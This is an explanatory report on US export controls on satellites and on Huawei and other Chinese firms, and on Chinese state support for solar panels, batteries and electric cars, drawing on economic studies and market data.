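Congress moved satellites and related equipment to the Munitions List, the government's list of military goods, in the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999 (Public Law 105-261). This transferred control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department, which applies the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* explains that Commerce had considered trade as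 well as security and worked to a 90-day timeline. The State Department gave priority to security and foreign policy and had no such timeline.

The law set further conditions for launches outside NATO and other major allied countries. The Secretary of Defense had to approve a plan for protecting the technology, and the National Security Agency had to approve one for encryption. Defense Department monitors attended technical discussions, launch preparations and the launch itself, at the company's expense. The company had to give notice of every meeting with the launch provider, and it needed a separate licence to help investigate a crash.

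Sales to allied customers were exempt from these conditions but still subject to ITAR. A satellite maker needed approval to discuss technical performance with a buyer, to give details to insurers (most of them in London), and to ship the satellite to its launch site. The average wait for permission to hold technical discussions rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. The State Department refused only about 1% of licence applications, so the main burden was delay and paperwork. Compliance cost the largest firms about 1% of their foreign sales and the smallest suppliers nearly 8% of theirs.

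The rules also applied to American parts inside foreign satellites. If a European satellite contained even a minor controlled component, its maker could not send it to China for a cheap launch. European firms therefore had a reason to replace American parts.

### "ITAR-free" satellites and lost sales

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space adopted a policy of building satellites without controlled American parts, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*. The company launched its first "ITAR-free" satellite on a Chinese rocket in April 2005. Other European firms advertised ITAR-free motors and propulsion systems.

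The main source for the standard account is a study by the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Commerce Department. It found that the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 52% in 1999–2001 and 41% in 2002–2005. The government also surveyed 202 American space companies and business units, which reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to ITAR licensing between 2003 and 2006, about 1% of their total sales but 17% of foreign sales.

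Some buyers said the rules affected their choice. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that the satellite operator Arabsat chose the European company Astrium over its usual American supplier in 2003, mainly because it feared licensing delays. Chinese operators had bought no satellites subject to American export rules since 1999 and had ordered at least six from Europe and Israel.

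The size of the loss is less certain. The companies in the survey wanted looser rules, and nobody can check whether they would have won each sale under such rules. The industry's trade association put the loss at $21 billion for 1999–2009, according to SpaceDaily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the survey's annual figure. A later government survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), put lost sales at between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009–2012. That is less per year than the earlier survey found, even though the later one covered far more organisations.

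### Why the starting share ranges from 63% to 83%

Published estimates of the American share before 1999 differ mainly because they measure different things. The 63% figure measures revenue and includes government satellites. Higher figures come from counting commercial satellites, regardless of size. In the late 1990s American firms built dozens of small satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar telephone networks. These fly in low orbits, whereas most large communications satellites are geostationary, meaning they stay above one point on the equator.

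| Measure | Before the controls | After |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing revenue, including government satellites (Air Force Research Laboratory) | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) |
| Geostationary communications satellites launched (Air Force Research Laboratory) | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% (2002–2006) |
| Commercial communications satellite manufacturing (The Space Review) | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (by about 2004) |
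| All commercial communications satellites launched (Air Force Research Laboratory) | 84% (1994–1998) | 65% (2002–2006) |

The Space Review does not explain its 83%, but it is so close to the count of all commercial satellites that it probably includes the telephone networks. American firms were bound to lose some of this share once they finished building the networks, whatever the export rules. The geostationary count leaves out both these networks and government satellites, so it is the fairest of these measures of competition for commercial customers. It shows a fall of 10 percentage points, less than half the fall in the revenue figure.

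### Hoffner's reply

Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that the standard account stops too early. The American share of satellite manufacturing revenue had nearly recovered by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while the controls still applied. This shows that the controls did not cause a permanent decline. But the figure includes government satellites, so a few expensive military ones could have raised it even if no foreign customers returned.

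Hoffner also points out that the industry records revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. The Space Review puts the delay at 20 to 30 months. With either delay, customers had ordered most of the satellites launched in 1999–2001 before the new rules took effect. The American share fell by 11 percentage points in those years, half of the total decline, so the rules cannot have caused much of that half.

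ITAR-free satellites cannot explain much of the second half either, since the first one did not fly until April 2005. Ordinary European satellites could still have gained from the controls. But the telecommunications crash came in the same period, and Hoffner considers it a major cause of the American losses. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and another American company, Teledesic, cancelled its planned network. CSIS's *Preserving America’s Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002), which strongly opposed the controls, accepted that exchange rates, new suppliers and European industrial policy had also contributed to the losses.

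Figures for new orders are better evidence against the controls because they avoid the delay. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reports that European makers won 16 orders for geostationary satellites in 2000, up from six in 1998, while California's makers went from 16 to 13. The head of Intelsat, one of the largest satellite operators, said it would pay slightly more for a foreign satellite because American firms had trouble providing even basic information. The State Department said that increased competition and technical faults in American satellites had also contributed to the decline. A few large contracts can change the totals in any one year, but Intelsat's statement makes it hard to believe that the rules had no effect.

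The Spacebus 4000, the best-known satellite sold as ITAR-free, turned out to contain controlled American parts. Suppliers such as Aeroflex, a New York company, had sold the parts without the required licences, and the US government later fined these suppliers. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, Alcatel's successor, had dropped its ITAR-free range. This undermines the claim that the controls had made European satellite makers independent of American parts. American firms may still have lost orders, because customers chose the satellite believing it was ITAR-free.

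### What the controls did to China's space industry

The controls targeted China, but few studies have measured their effect there, and Hoffner calls for research on whether they slowed the country's progress. Under the controls, American satellites stopped flying on Chinese rockets, so Hughes and Loral could no longer advise Chinese engineers through those launches. The controls could not undo what the engineers had already learned.

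The controls most clearly damaged China's launch business. Kan records no commercial Chinese launches between 2000 and October 2003. China then had to look for customers in Asia, Africa and South America, and for European satellites without American parts. The American Academy counts 15 commercial Chinese launches between 2002 and early 2009.

Chinese operators could still buy satellites from Europe and Israel, and China developed its own large communications satellite, the DFH-4, which it sold to Nigeria and Venezuela. Critics cite these sales as evidence that controls create substitutes, an argument made again about the later controls on Huawei. The rules may have helped the DFH-4 by keeping American competitors out of China, but the ambition behind it predated the rules. China launched its first satellite in 1970, and in 1993 the head of its satellite academy hoped to sell satellites of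 world standard by 2000.

In November 2014 the United States returned most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's export rules but kept the ban on sending them, or their American parts, to China. The change therefore made trade with allies easier but left untested what would happen if American firms could again compete for Chinese customers.

### The recovery in commercial launch

American rocket makers lost business in the same years as American satellite makers. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the rocket makers' share of the international commercial launch market fell from 40% in 1996–2000 to 20% in 2002–2006, mainly because competitors charged less. In 2011 they carried out none of the world's 18 commercial launches.

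The recovery came from SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002. Its Falcon 9 rocket carried its first commercial satellite towards geostationary orbit in December 2013, for the Luxembourg operator SES. In 2016 SpaceX advertised a launch for about $62 million, while a launch on the Atlas V, an established American rocket, cost more than $100 million. By 2017 American rockets accounted for well over half of the world's commercial launches, although this count includes cargo flights for NASA.

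SpaceX's low prices won back customers before the company reused any rockets. It first landed a Falcon 9 booster after an orbital launch in December 2015 and first reused one in March 2017, more than three years after the SES launch. Reuse then helped the company keep its prices low and launch more often.

NASA's money was essential to this success. In 2006 the agency agreed to pay SpaceX $278 million, later raised to $396 million, as the company met milestones in developing a rocket and a cargo spacecraft. In December 2008 NASA ordered 12 cargo flights for $1.6 billion, 18 months before the first Falcon 9 flew. SpaceX could then sell the same rocket to commercial customers. It spent about $300 million developing the Falcon 9, whereas NASA estimated, using its cost model, that a traditional government programme would have needed nearly $4 billion.

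Rockets stayed under ITAR throughout, so American launch firms did not need looser export rules to win back foreign customers. The comparison with satellites is imperfect, because a launch customer never takes possession of the rocket. The controls also helped American launch firms by keeping any satellite with American parts off Chinese rockets. Chinese launch bids were as much as 40% below Western ones. The 1998 law listed protecting the American launch industry among its aims.

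However, that protection had existed since 1999, and American firms still lost their commercial business to European and Russian rockets. Public money alone does not explain the recovery either, because the older American launch companies also had large government contracts. NASA's agreements with SpaceX differed in that they paid fixed amounts for results. SpaceX had to cover any cost overruns itself, which gave it a strong reason to build a cheap rocket.

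## Huawei and other Chinese firms under US export controls

The satellite controls covered a class of products, but after 2018 the United States relied more on the Entity List, which names individual organisations. According to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), it had never added more than 25 Chinese firms in a year before then, but it added 308 in 2024.

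Huawei is the best-known of these firms. The controls cut it off from advanced chips and caused it to lose most of its phone business. By 2025 its revenue had almost returned to its 2020 peak, and in the third quarter of 2026 it sold more phones in China than any other company. Studies of other listed firms suggest that Huawei's recovery was unusual.

### From American parts to foreign-made chips

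In January 2019 American prosecutors unsealed charges that Huawei had evaded sanctions on Iran and stolen trade secrets. Huawei pleaded not guilty. In May the Commerce Department cited the Iran allegations when it put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell Huawei almost anything of American origin, and officials would normally refuse one.

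The listing stopped Google from providing its services to Huawei, which led Huawei to develop its own operating system, according to the World Bank study *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024). Huawei could still use the free, open-source part of Android, but its new phones came without Google's app store or maps. This hurt sales in Europe but mattered little in China, where Google's services were already unavailable. Huawei's phone sales rose from 206 million in 2018 to 240 million in 2019.

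After the listing, Huawei could also still get advanced chips from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC made the phone processors that Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed. It could keep supplying them because a foreign-made product usually needed an American licence only if controlled American content made up more than 25% of its value.

In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended its controls to Huawei-designed chips that foreign factories made with American equipment or software. In August it added chips designed by other companies. Nearly every advanced chip factory used American equipment, so the United States could restrict Huawei's supply even though the factories were abroad. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September.

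### Huawei's revenue, profit and research

| Billion yuan | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 721 | 859 | 891 | 637 | 642 | 704 | 862 | 881 |
| Net profit | 59 | 63 | 65 | 114 | 36 | 87 | 63 | 68 |
| Research and development | 102 | 132 | 142 | 143 | 161 | 165 | 180 | 192 |

Huawei sold about 189 million phones in 2020, partly by using stockpiled chips. In 2021 it sold about 35 million, and its revenue from consumer products halved. Some of this fall came from the sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. The buyers included a state-owned company in Shenzhen, and under its new owners Honor could buy foreign chips again. Huawei's revenue from telecoms operators fell by only 7% in 2021. Networks need far fewer chips than a phone business of Huawei's size, so its stockpile probably lasted longer for network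 equipment.

Profit is a poor measure of how Huawei coped with the export controls, because selling businesses raised it in some years. The sale of Honor contributed to the record profit of 2021. In 2024 profit fell by 28% even though revenue grew by 22%, which Huawei attributed to higher investment and the lack of gains from selling businesses, according to AP's *China's telecoms giant Huawei Technologies says its profit fell 28%* (2025).

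Huawei's research spending rose every year, and Huawei (2026) puts the total for the past decade at 1.382 trillion yuan. Spending grew faster before the controls than after them. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) puts it at 59.6 billion yuan in 2015, which implies growth of about 19% a year from 2015 to 2018, compared with about 10% a year from 2018 to 2025. Research still rose from 14% of revenue in 2018 to 22% in 2025, because revenue grew much more slowly.

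Huawei's revenue recovery also looks weaker beside what the company might have earned without the controls. If revenue had grown by 5% a year after 2020, a modest rate by Huawei's earlier standards, it would have reached about 1,137 billion yuan in 2025, but actual revenue was 23% lower than that. Reuters' *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Barely a Tenth of 2024* (2026) reports that the loss of advanced chips and Android was still hurting the company.

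### A Chinese processor and operating system

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main processor was made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, using a 7-nanometre process. Smaller numbers denote newer generations of chip manufacturing. The United States had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that officials would normally refuse licences for items needed only to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. SMIC had therefore passed the point at which the United States had tried to stop it.

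The chip was still well behind the best foreign ones. TSMC had begun mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018, about five years earlier. Huawei's Mate 40 phone of 2020 had used a more advanced 5-nanometre chip from TSMC, so the controls had set Huawei back a generation. SMIC also depended on imported equipment that it could no longer freely replace or upgrade. Even so, the new phone sold well in China, and consumer products and car technology were Huawei's fastest-growing businesses in 2024.

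Replacing Android was a different problem because operating systems have strong network effects: users want a system with many apps, and developers write apps for systems with many users. Huawei launched HarmonyOS in 2019 and initially kept it compatible with Android apps, which gave it time to attract developers. Version 5, released in 2024, dropped that compatibility. By the end of 2025, more than 36 million devices ran version 5 or 6, and Huawei's store had more than 350,000 apps and services, according to TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI HarmonyOS and auto momentum in annual report* (2026). HarmonyOS is a real alternative in China but still a small one, since Chinese consumers buy about 58 million new phones a quarter.

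IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026) gives Huawei 21.1% of Chinese phone shipments in the third quarter of 2026, up from 15.2% a year earlier. Apple came second with 17.8%. Huawei's shipments grew by 17.3%, to about 12.2 million, while the market shrank by 15.4% because more expensive memory chips had raised phone prices. If the market had stayed the same size, those shipments would have given Huawei a share of about 18%, so more than half of its gain in share came from its competitors' decline.

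### Bans on 5G equipment

Huawei also faced bans on where it could sell, separate from the export controls on what it could buy. Several governments feared that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on 5G mobile networks. They cited Chinese laws of 2014 and 2017 that require companies to help with intelligence work. Huawei denied that it would help.

Australia kept Huawei out of its 5G networks in August 2018. In the same month, an American law barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's equipment. The American chip rule later caused Huawei to lose customers as well as suppliers. Britain had planned to allow Huawei a limited role, but it reversed the decision in July 2020, after the rule meant that Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around different chips. British security officials said they could not be confident that the redesigned equipment would be safe.

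British operators had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2020 and must remove what they already have by the end of 2027. The government expected its restrictions to delay 5G by two to three years in total and to cost up to £2 billion.

In the United States, Huawei's main customers were small rural operators that had chosen it for its low prices. Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020 to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. The operators' approved costs came to $4.98 billion, so the government could at first pay only about 40% of each claim. Congress authorised the other $3.08 billion four years later. Because of the delay, some operators kept running equipment they couldn't afford to replace, even though the government considered it a security risk.

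No large American company made the radio equipment that operators giving up Huawei needed. Lucent, which had grown out of AT&T's manufacturing business, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nokia of Finland bought the combined company in 2016. Motorola sold most of its network business to a Nokia joint venture in 2011. The operators therefore turned mainly to Nokia, Ericsson of Sweden and Samsung of South Korea.

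The United States could restrict Huawei's sales of network equipment, but it had to rely on companies from allied countries to out-compete Huawei. Those companies had their own interests in China. After Sweden banned Huawei in October 2020, Chinese operators gave Ericsson a much smaller share of their orders. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $1.5 billion to develop networks that combine equipment from different makers, partly to help American firms enter the market. But the United States still has no large supplier of complete mobile networks.

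### How economists estimate the effect of controls

Huawei's accounts do not show how it would have done without the controls. Economists often estimate the effect of controls on groups of firms with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the firms under controls changed, then subtract the change at similar firms that were not.

In an invented example, research spending rises from 100 million to 130 million yuan at listed firms and from 100 million to 120 million at similar unlisted firms. The estimated effect of listing is 10 million yuan, the listed firms' increase of 30 million minus the unlisted firms' 20 million. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the controls. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still not proven. No other company is similar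 enough to Huawei for this kind of comparison.

Four studies use this method on Chinese firms, and their results seem to conflict. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 rule that controlled particular goods. The other three examine firms on the Entity List.

| Study | What the United States controlled | Years of data | Main estimates |
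|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 59 categories of goods from 2007 | 2000–2013 | Research spending +49.1%, patent applications +41.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Firms listed in 2013–2019 | 2006–2021 | Patent applications −9.9%, or −14.0% after adjusting for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Firms listed in 2018–2022 | 2015–2022 | No clear change in research spending |
| Albertson and colleagues | Firms on the Entity List | 2012–2024 | Revenue −58%, employment −33%, assets −36%, no clear change in solvency |

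### When the United States controls goods

The 2007 rule required American exporters to get a licence for certain dual-use goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China. Many exporters found this hard to judge and avoided the sales. The first draft covered 77 categories of goods, but officials dropped 18 after a review. Liu and colleagues compare Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. This is better than comparing them with Chinese industry as a whole, because officials had originally considered both groups of goods worth controlling.

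Affected firms' imports of the controlled goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% overall, so suppliers in other countries made up only part of the loss. The firms increased their patenting in many fields, including ones unrelated to the controlled goods, and most of the increase came from private firms. The affected firms' sales fell by just 3.4%.

Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods also filed 361% more patent applications in related technologies, but from a very low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm a year, from roughly one for every 50 firms to one for every 11.

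Liu and colleagues may overstate the increase because of how they identify these suppliers. The tax records they use begin in 2014, so they assume that firms selling to the affected importers that year had also supplied them earlier. A firm that won these customers by developing a substitute after 2007 would therefore count as an existing supplier, while one that tried and failed might not appear.

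When Liu and colleagues compare each affected firm with a closely similar one, patenting still rises clearly, but the rise in research spending could be due to chance. Officials dropped the 18 categories for reasons that included their military uses and whether China could buy them elsewhere, so the firms that imported them may have differed from other firms in ways the data do not capture. More patents also do not prove that Chinese firms learned to make the controlled goods as well as American firms did.

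### When the United States lists firms

A firm on the Entity List loses access to many types of product. Albertson and colleagues find that listed firms' revenue is 35% lower in the first year after listing and falls further in later years. Electronics and computer firms lose revenue fastest, as one would expect if they depend most on American technology.

Albertson and colleagues suggest that limits on what listed firms can buy reduce their sales so much because the firms may be unable to fill orders, may have to sell worse products, or may lose customers who consider them risky. All three happened to Huawei, which ran short of phone chips, sold phones without Google's services outside China, and lost its place in British networks because of doubts about its future equipment.

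Solvency here compares what a firm owns with what it owes. The finding on it is limited because the study includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, which excludes those that closed soon after listing. The survivors shrank without becoming clearly more indebted relative to their size, but the study cannot show how many firms failed. Only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese firms had enough data.

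The study may also overstate the loss to China, because it cannot track business that listed firms move to related companies. Honor's sales, for example, disappeared from Huawei's accounts in 2020, but Honor kept making phones and still had 13% of the Chinese market in late 2026.

These averages are also a poor guide to Huawei. The firms in the study had average revenue of about 700 million yuan before listing, roughly a thousandth of Huawei's. Huawei's revenue fell 29% from 2020 to 2021 and then recovered, while the typical firm in the study lost more and had not recovered after five years. Huawei could draw on large profits, its own chip designers and a loyal home market, which most smaller firms lack.

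Hayakawa and Yang study firms listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges, so their sample also excludes Huawei. They offer a good explanation for why some earlier studies found that listed firms became more innovative. Those studies often divided research spending by total assets. If a firm keeps spending 10 million yuan on research while its assets fall from 100 million to 94 million, the ratio rises from 10% to 10.6%. One of Hayakawa and Yang's three methods finds a fall in assets of about this size, but the other two find no clear change.

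They also find that government subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23% in the year of listing. The increase was concentrated among firms for which American officials would normally refuse licences. Firms with a better chance of getting licences built up inventories instead. Both responses may have helped firms maintain their research budgets, at a cost to the Chinese government or the firms.

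Unlike Albertson and colleagues, Hayakawa and Yang find no clear fall in income. One likely reason is that they count every company in a listed corporate group as sanctioned, even those not on the list themselves, which would dilute the effect. They also follow firms for only a year after the year of listing, too short a time to see the later losses or the results of new research.

### Losing American collaborators

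Cao and colleagues use patents as a partial measure of research output and adjust for quality by counting how often later patents cite each one. The entire decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. After listing, these firms worked with fewer Americans and filed fewer patents. Firms without such partners did not file fewer patents, and some may have filed more.

This suggests that the Entity List slowed research by reducing personal contact between inventors as well as by denying firms equipment. That fits the Bucy panel's view that know-how spreads most effectively through teaching and close cooperation. The losses were smaller for firms that already held many patents, which may help explain why a company as experienced as Huawei could keep developing new products.

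The study covers only the first few years after most of the listings, so it cannot show whether firms later made up for their lost partners. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. If American inventors stopped reading or citing listed firms' work, the firms' patents would seem to get worse even if their inventions did not.

### How the findings fit together

The 2007 rule took away one type of input but left firms free to buy other American goods and work with American inventors. Their sales barely fell, so they still had money for research, and they had a strong reason to do more of it. A listing also gives a firm a reason to find substitutes, but it removes many inputs, partners and customers at once. A firm that loses half its revenue will struggle to increase its research budget unless the government helps.

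The length of follow-up also matters, because Liu and colleagues found that the increase in patenting grew over the six years after the rule, and most of the data on listed firms stop sooner. Albertson and colleagues report that the value of listed firms' intangible assets, which include patents, begins to recover in the fourth year, and they suspect that new patents are the reason. Few firms in their data had been listed for that long, so this is only a hint that listed firms may eventually follow the earlier pattern.

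The studies also cover different firms. When a listed firm replaces an American supplier with a Chinese one, the listed firm may be worse off while its new supplier gains a customer and a reason to innovate. Crosignani and colleagues find that listed Chinese firms formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, enough that their total number of suppliers did not clearly change. Cao and colleagues find a similar split in patenting, which rose modestly in fields that supply knowledge to the targeted technologies and fell in fields that build on them.

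None of the four studies adds up these gains and losses for China as a whole. The Entity List could therefore weaken nearly every firm on it and still strengthen the Chinese suppliers the United States most wants to hold back. SMIC's 7-nanometre chip is an example. Before 2020 Huawei had little reason to buy its best processors from SMIC, because TSMC's were better, but the controls gave SMIC one of the world's largest phone makers as a customer.

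### What American suppliers lost

American suppliers lost revenue too. Crosignani and colleagues find that the share prices of 156 suppliers fell by an average of 2.5%, relative to what market movements would predict, in the 20 days after the United States restricted one of their Chinese customers. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost about $130 billion. Compared with similar firms that also exported to China, affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Banks also lent them less and charged them higher interest.

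The suppliers stopped selling to more Chinese firms than the law required. They became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that were not under controls, and less likely to take on new Chinese customers. They may have feared that these customers would pass goods on to listed firms or soon be listed themselves. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not replace the lost business with new customers at home or in allied countries.

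The $130 billion reflects what investors expected at the time, including any fear of further controls or Chinese retaliation, and does not measure lost sales. The estimates for revenue and employment may be somewhat high because Crosignani and colleagues leave out 17 of the 156 suppliers, whose share prices did not react most strongly to the first restriction on their customer. Including those suppliers gives results that point the same way but are less precise.

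As Bill Perry had feared, non-American companies that supplied the same Chinese firms saw their revenue rise, especially those in countries allied with the United States. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuits onto chips, kept selling some of its equipment to Chinese firms for years before the Dutch government restricted those exports.

It is less clear whether the lost sales also reduced American firms' research. Crosignani and colleagues find no clear fall in the suppliers' investment in buildings and equipment, but their main results do not cover research spending. Cao and colleagues find that American firms with Chinese research partners filed fewer patents after their field came under controls, but they find no such drop for American firms in those fields as a whole.

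## Solar panels, batteries and electric cars

While the United States was cutting off Huawei's supply of advanced chips, Chinese firms were becoming the world's largest makers of solar panels, batteries and electric cars. Western governments had done little to keep the technology out of China, and Chinese governments had supported these industries for years. The industries are therefore a good test of how much state support contributes to a lead.

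The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes market shares for these industries. Its *Recent trends* covers solar, and its *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) covers batteries and cars.

| Product | Year | China's share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Finished solar panels | 2024 | 80% |
| Silicon wafers and polysilicon for panels | 2024 | 90% |
| Battery cells | 2025 | Over 80% |
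| Anode material for car batteries | 2025 | Over 90% |
| Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids | 2025 | Nearly 75% |

Chinese carmakers supplied 60% of the electric cars sold worldwide in 2025, while European and North American carmakers supplied about 15% each, according to the IEA's *Close to 30% of cars sold this year* (2026). Factories in China have a larger share than Chinese carmakers, partly because Tesla and other foreign firms also make cars there.

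### How Chinese governments supported the industries

China's city governments began supporting the solar industry before the central government did. *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*, from the University of California institute IGCC, describes an industry that grew through exports, with help from local governments, until the 2009 financial crisis. European governments then cut the subsidies that had created much of the demand, and China's central government began to build a home market to save the manufacturers.

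City officials had a personal reason to help, since their promotion depended partly on local growth. Hefei offered a 12% subsidy for new solar production lines, and Guilin paid 10,000 yuan to firms whose research centres won provincial certification. The city of Beijing subsidised panel installation at 1 yuan per watt.

The central government took the lead on electric cars. It made them a research priority in 2001, began paying subsidies to buyers in 2009 and exempted electric cars from sales tax in 2014. From January 2016 to June 2019, a car qualified for the buyer subsidy only if its battery came from an approved Chinese supplier. The main buyer subsidy ended in December 2022, but the tax exemption continued.

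Firms also got cheap finance. CSIS's *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024) cites a World Bank finding that Chinese car firms borrowed at about 2% in 2022, half the average rate for commercial and industrial loans. The city of Hefei invested 5 billion yuan in the carmaker NIO in 2020 and sold most of its stake two years later. CATL, the largest battery maker, reported subsidies of $77 million in 2018 and $809 million in 2023.

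CSIS estimates that Chinese government support for electric cars totalled $230.9 billion from 2009 to 2023, mostly in rebates and tax exemptions for buyers. The estimate leaves out cheap credit, cheap land and aid to battery makers, but it probably overstates the tax exemption. CSIS puts the exemption at $39.6 billion in 2023, while China's tax authority reported $17.2 billion.

*Global Clean Investment Monitor* (Deese, Sidner and colleagues, 2025) compares support for electric cars and batteries in China, Europe and the United States. Its figures imply that China spent about $158 billion between 2018 and 2024.

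| | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies as a share of GDP, 2024 | 0.19% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Share of subsidies going to manufacturing, 2018–2024 | 46% | 11% | About 30% |
| Average buyer subsidy per car, 2018 | $9,800 | $8,500 | $6,900 |
| Average buyer subsidy per car, 2024 | $1,500 | $6,500 | $6,400 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates China's relative spending because it includes Chinese local governments but not American states or European local authorities. By 2024, Europe and the United States were spending more than four times as much per car on buyer subsidies as China, so these subsidies alone cannot explain China's lead. China stood out more for how much it gave manufacturers.

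### What local subsidies did for solar

In *Ray of Hope?* (2025), Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues estimate the effect of local solar subsidies by comparing Chinese cities from 2004 to 2020. They found 78 city subsidies in a national database of regulations. By 2020, 43 of the 358 cities had adopted at least one.

The researchers use a refined form of difference-in-differences, the method economists also applied to firms on the Entity List. Cities with subsidies might have been growing faster anyway, so they compare them with a weighted average of cities that never had subsidies. They choose the weights so that both groups follow similar paths before the subsidies begin.

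After a city adopted a subsidy, its solar firms filed about 64% more patents, or 21.5 a year instead of 13.1. The number of solar firms rose by about 21%, and their combined revenue rose by about 371 million yuan a year. The effects on patents and firm numbers lasted at least 13 years. Production subsidies more than doubled patenting, but subsidies for installing panels had no clear effect on local manufacturers, probably because buyers could get panels from other cities.

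Some of these gains might have come at the expense of other cities. To estimate the effect on China as a whole, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues build a model in which cities compete for business but also learn from one another's inventions. They conclude that local subsidies account for 45% of the growth in solar innovation, 38% of the growth in revenue and half of the fall in prices.

The first two percentages seem too low because they divide the subsidies' effect by the level reached in 2020 instead of by the growth since 2006. Dividing by growth gives about 53% for innovation and 46% for revenue. The subsidies explain half of the fall in prices in the model, but that fall is only 50%, whereas actual world panel prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019.

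Banares-Sanchez and colleagues also find that each dollar of subsidy brought China $1.65 in benefits, not counting cleaner air or lower carbon emissions. They measure these benefits by the change in manufacturers' revenue. Revenue includes the money spent on labour and materials, so this measure overstates the benefits if other industries could have used those workers and materials. The data also end before the industry's recent heavy losses.

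Their case for research subsidies is stronger. Concentrating the same total budget on research would have raised consumers' gains from 12% to 52%, because firms learn from one another's inventions. However, every city that subsidised research also subsidised production, so this result depends on the model to separate their effects.

### How a learning curve works

Subsidies can have lasting effects if firms become more efficient as they produce more, as memory-chip makers did. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in unit cost each time total past output doubles. If the first unit cost is *C* and the fall per doubling is *r*, the cost after *n* doublings is

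*C* × (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

Suppose a battery costs $100 and the cost falls by 20% each time total output doubles. The battery costs $80 after one doubling, then $64, $51.20, $40.96 and, after five doublings, $32.77. By then, total output is 32 times as large.

Each doubling of a firm's experience takes more production than the one before. A firm that has made 1,000 batteries needs to make only 1,000 more, while a firm that has made a million needs to make another million. A new firm can therefore cut its costs quickly if it finds enough customers, and a government can provide them by subsidising sales or keeping competitors out.

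### Learning in car batteries

This effect is hard to measure because better research, cheaper materials and larger factories also reduce costs as output grows. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) try to separate these causes in *Drive Down the Cost*, using data on electric cars sold between 2013 and 2020 in 13 countries that accounted for more than 95% of world sales.

Battery makers keep their costs secret, so the researchers estimate those costs from car prices and a model of how carmakers and suppliers set prices. They use government subsidies to isolate the effect of experience on costs. A battery supplier gets more orders if its customers sell cars in countries with generous subsidies, whether or not the supplier is efficient. If its costs then fall faster than other suppliers' costs, experience is a likely cause. China's 2016 battery rule provides a similar test, because it suddenly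 gave approved suppliers more business.

Battery costs fell by 9.2% each time a supplier's output doubled. At this rate, a $100 battery would still cost about $62 after five doublings. Stanford SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary from a research centre on China's economy, reports that experience explains 42% of the total fall in battery costs, while technological progress across the industry explains 34%. In an earlier version of the study, costs fell by 7.5% per doubling and experience explained about 36% of the total fall, so the exact figures depend on modelling choices.

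Learning also made buyer subsidies more effective. In the model, subsidies alone raise world sales by 28% and learning alone by 95%. Together they raise sales by 204%, because extra sales make batteries cheaper, which leads to still more sales.

China's battery rule helped Chinese suppliers gain this experience. The share of electric cars sold in China that had Chinese batteries rose from below 70% in 2016 to nearly 90% in 2019, according to Barwick and colleagues. Outside China, the share of electric models using them rose from almost nothing in 2016 to 11% in 2020.

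The rule initially replaced efficient Japanese and Korean suppliers with more expensive Chinese ones. It cost other economies an estimated $7.64 billion, and Chinese drivers paid higher prices. China still gained overall because its suppliers were at a stage when more experience cut their costs quickly. If China had introduced the rule five years later, it would have lost more than it gained.

The effects also depended on where carmakers bought their batteries. China imported few electric cars and made most of its own batteries, so it kept about 93% of the worldwide gains from its buyer subsidies. The European Union kept only 26% of the gains from its subsidies, which often helped foreign producers.

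### Tariffs on solar panels and cars

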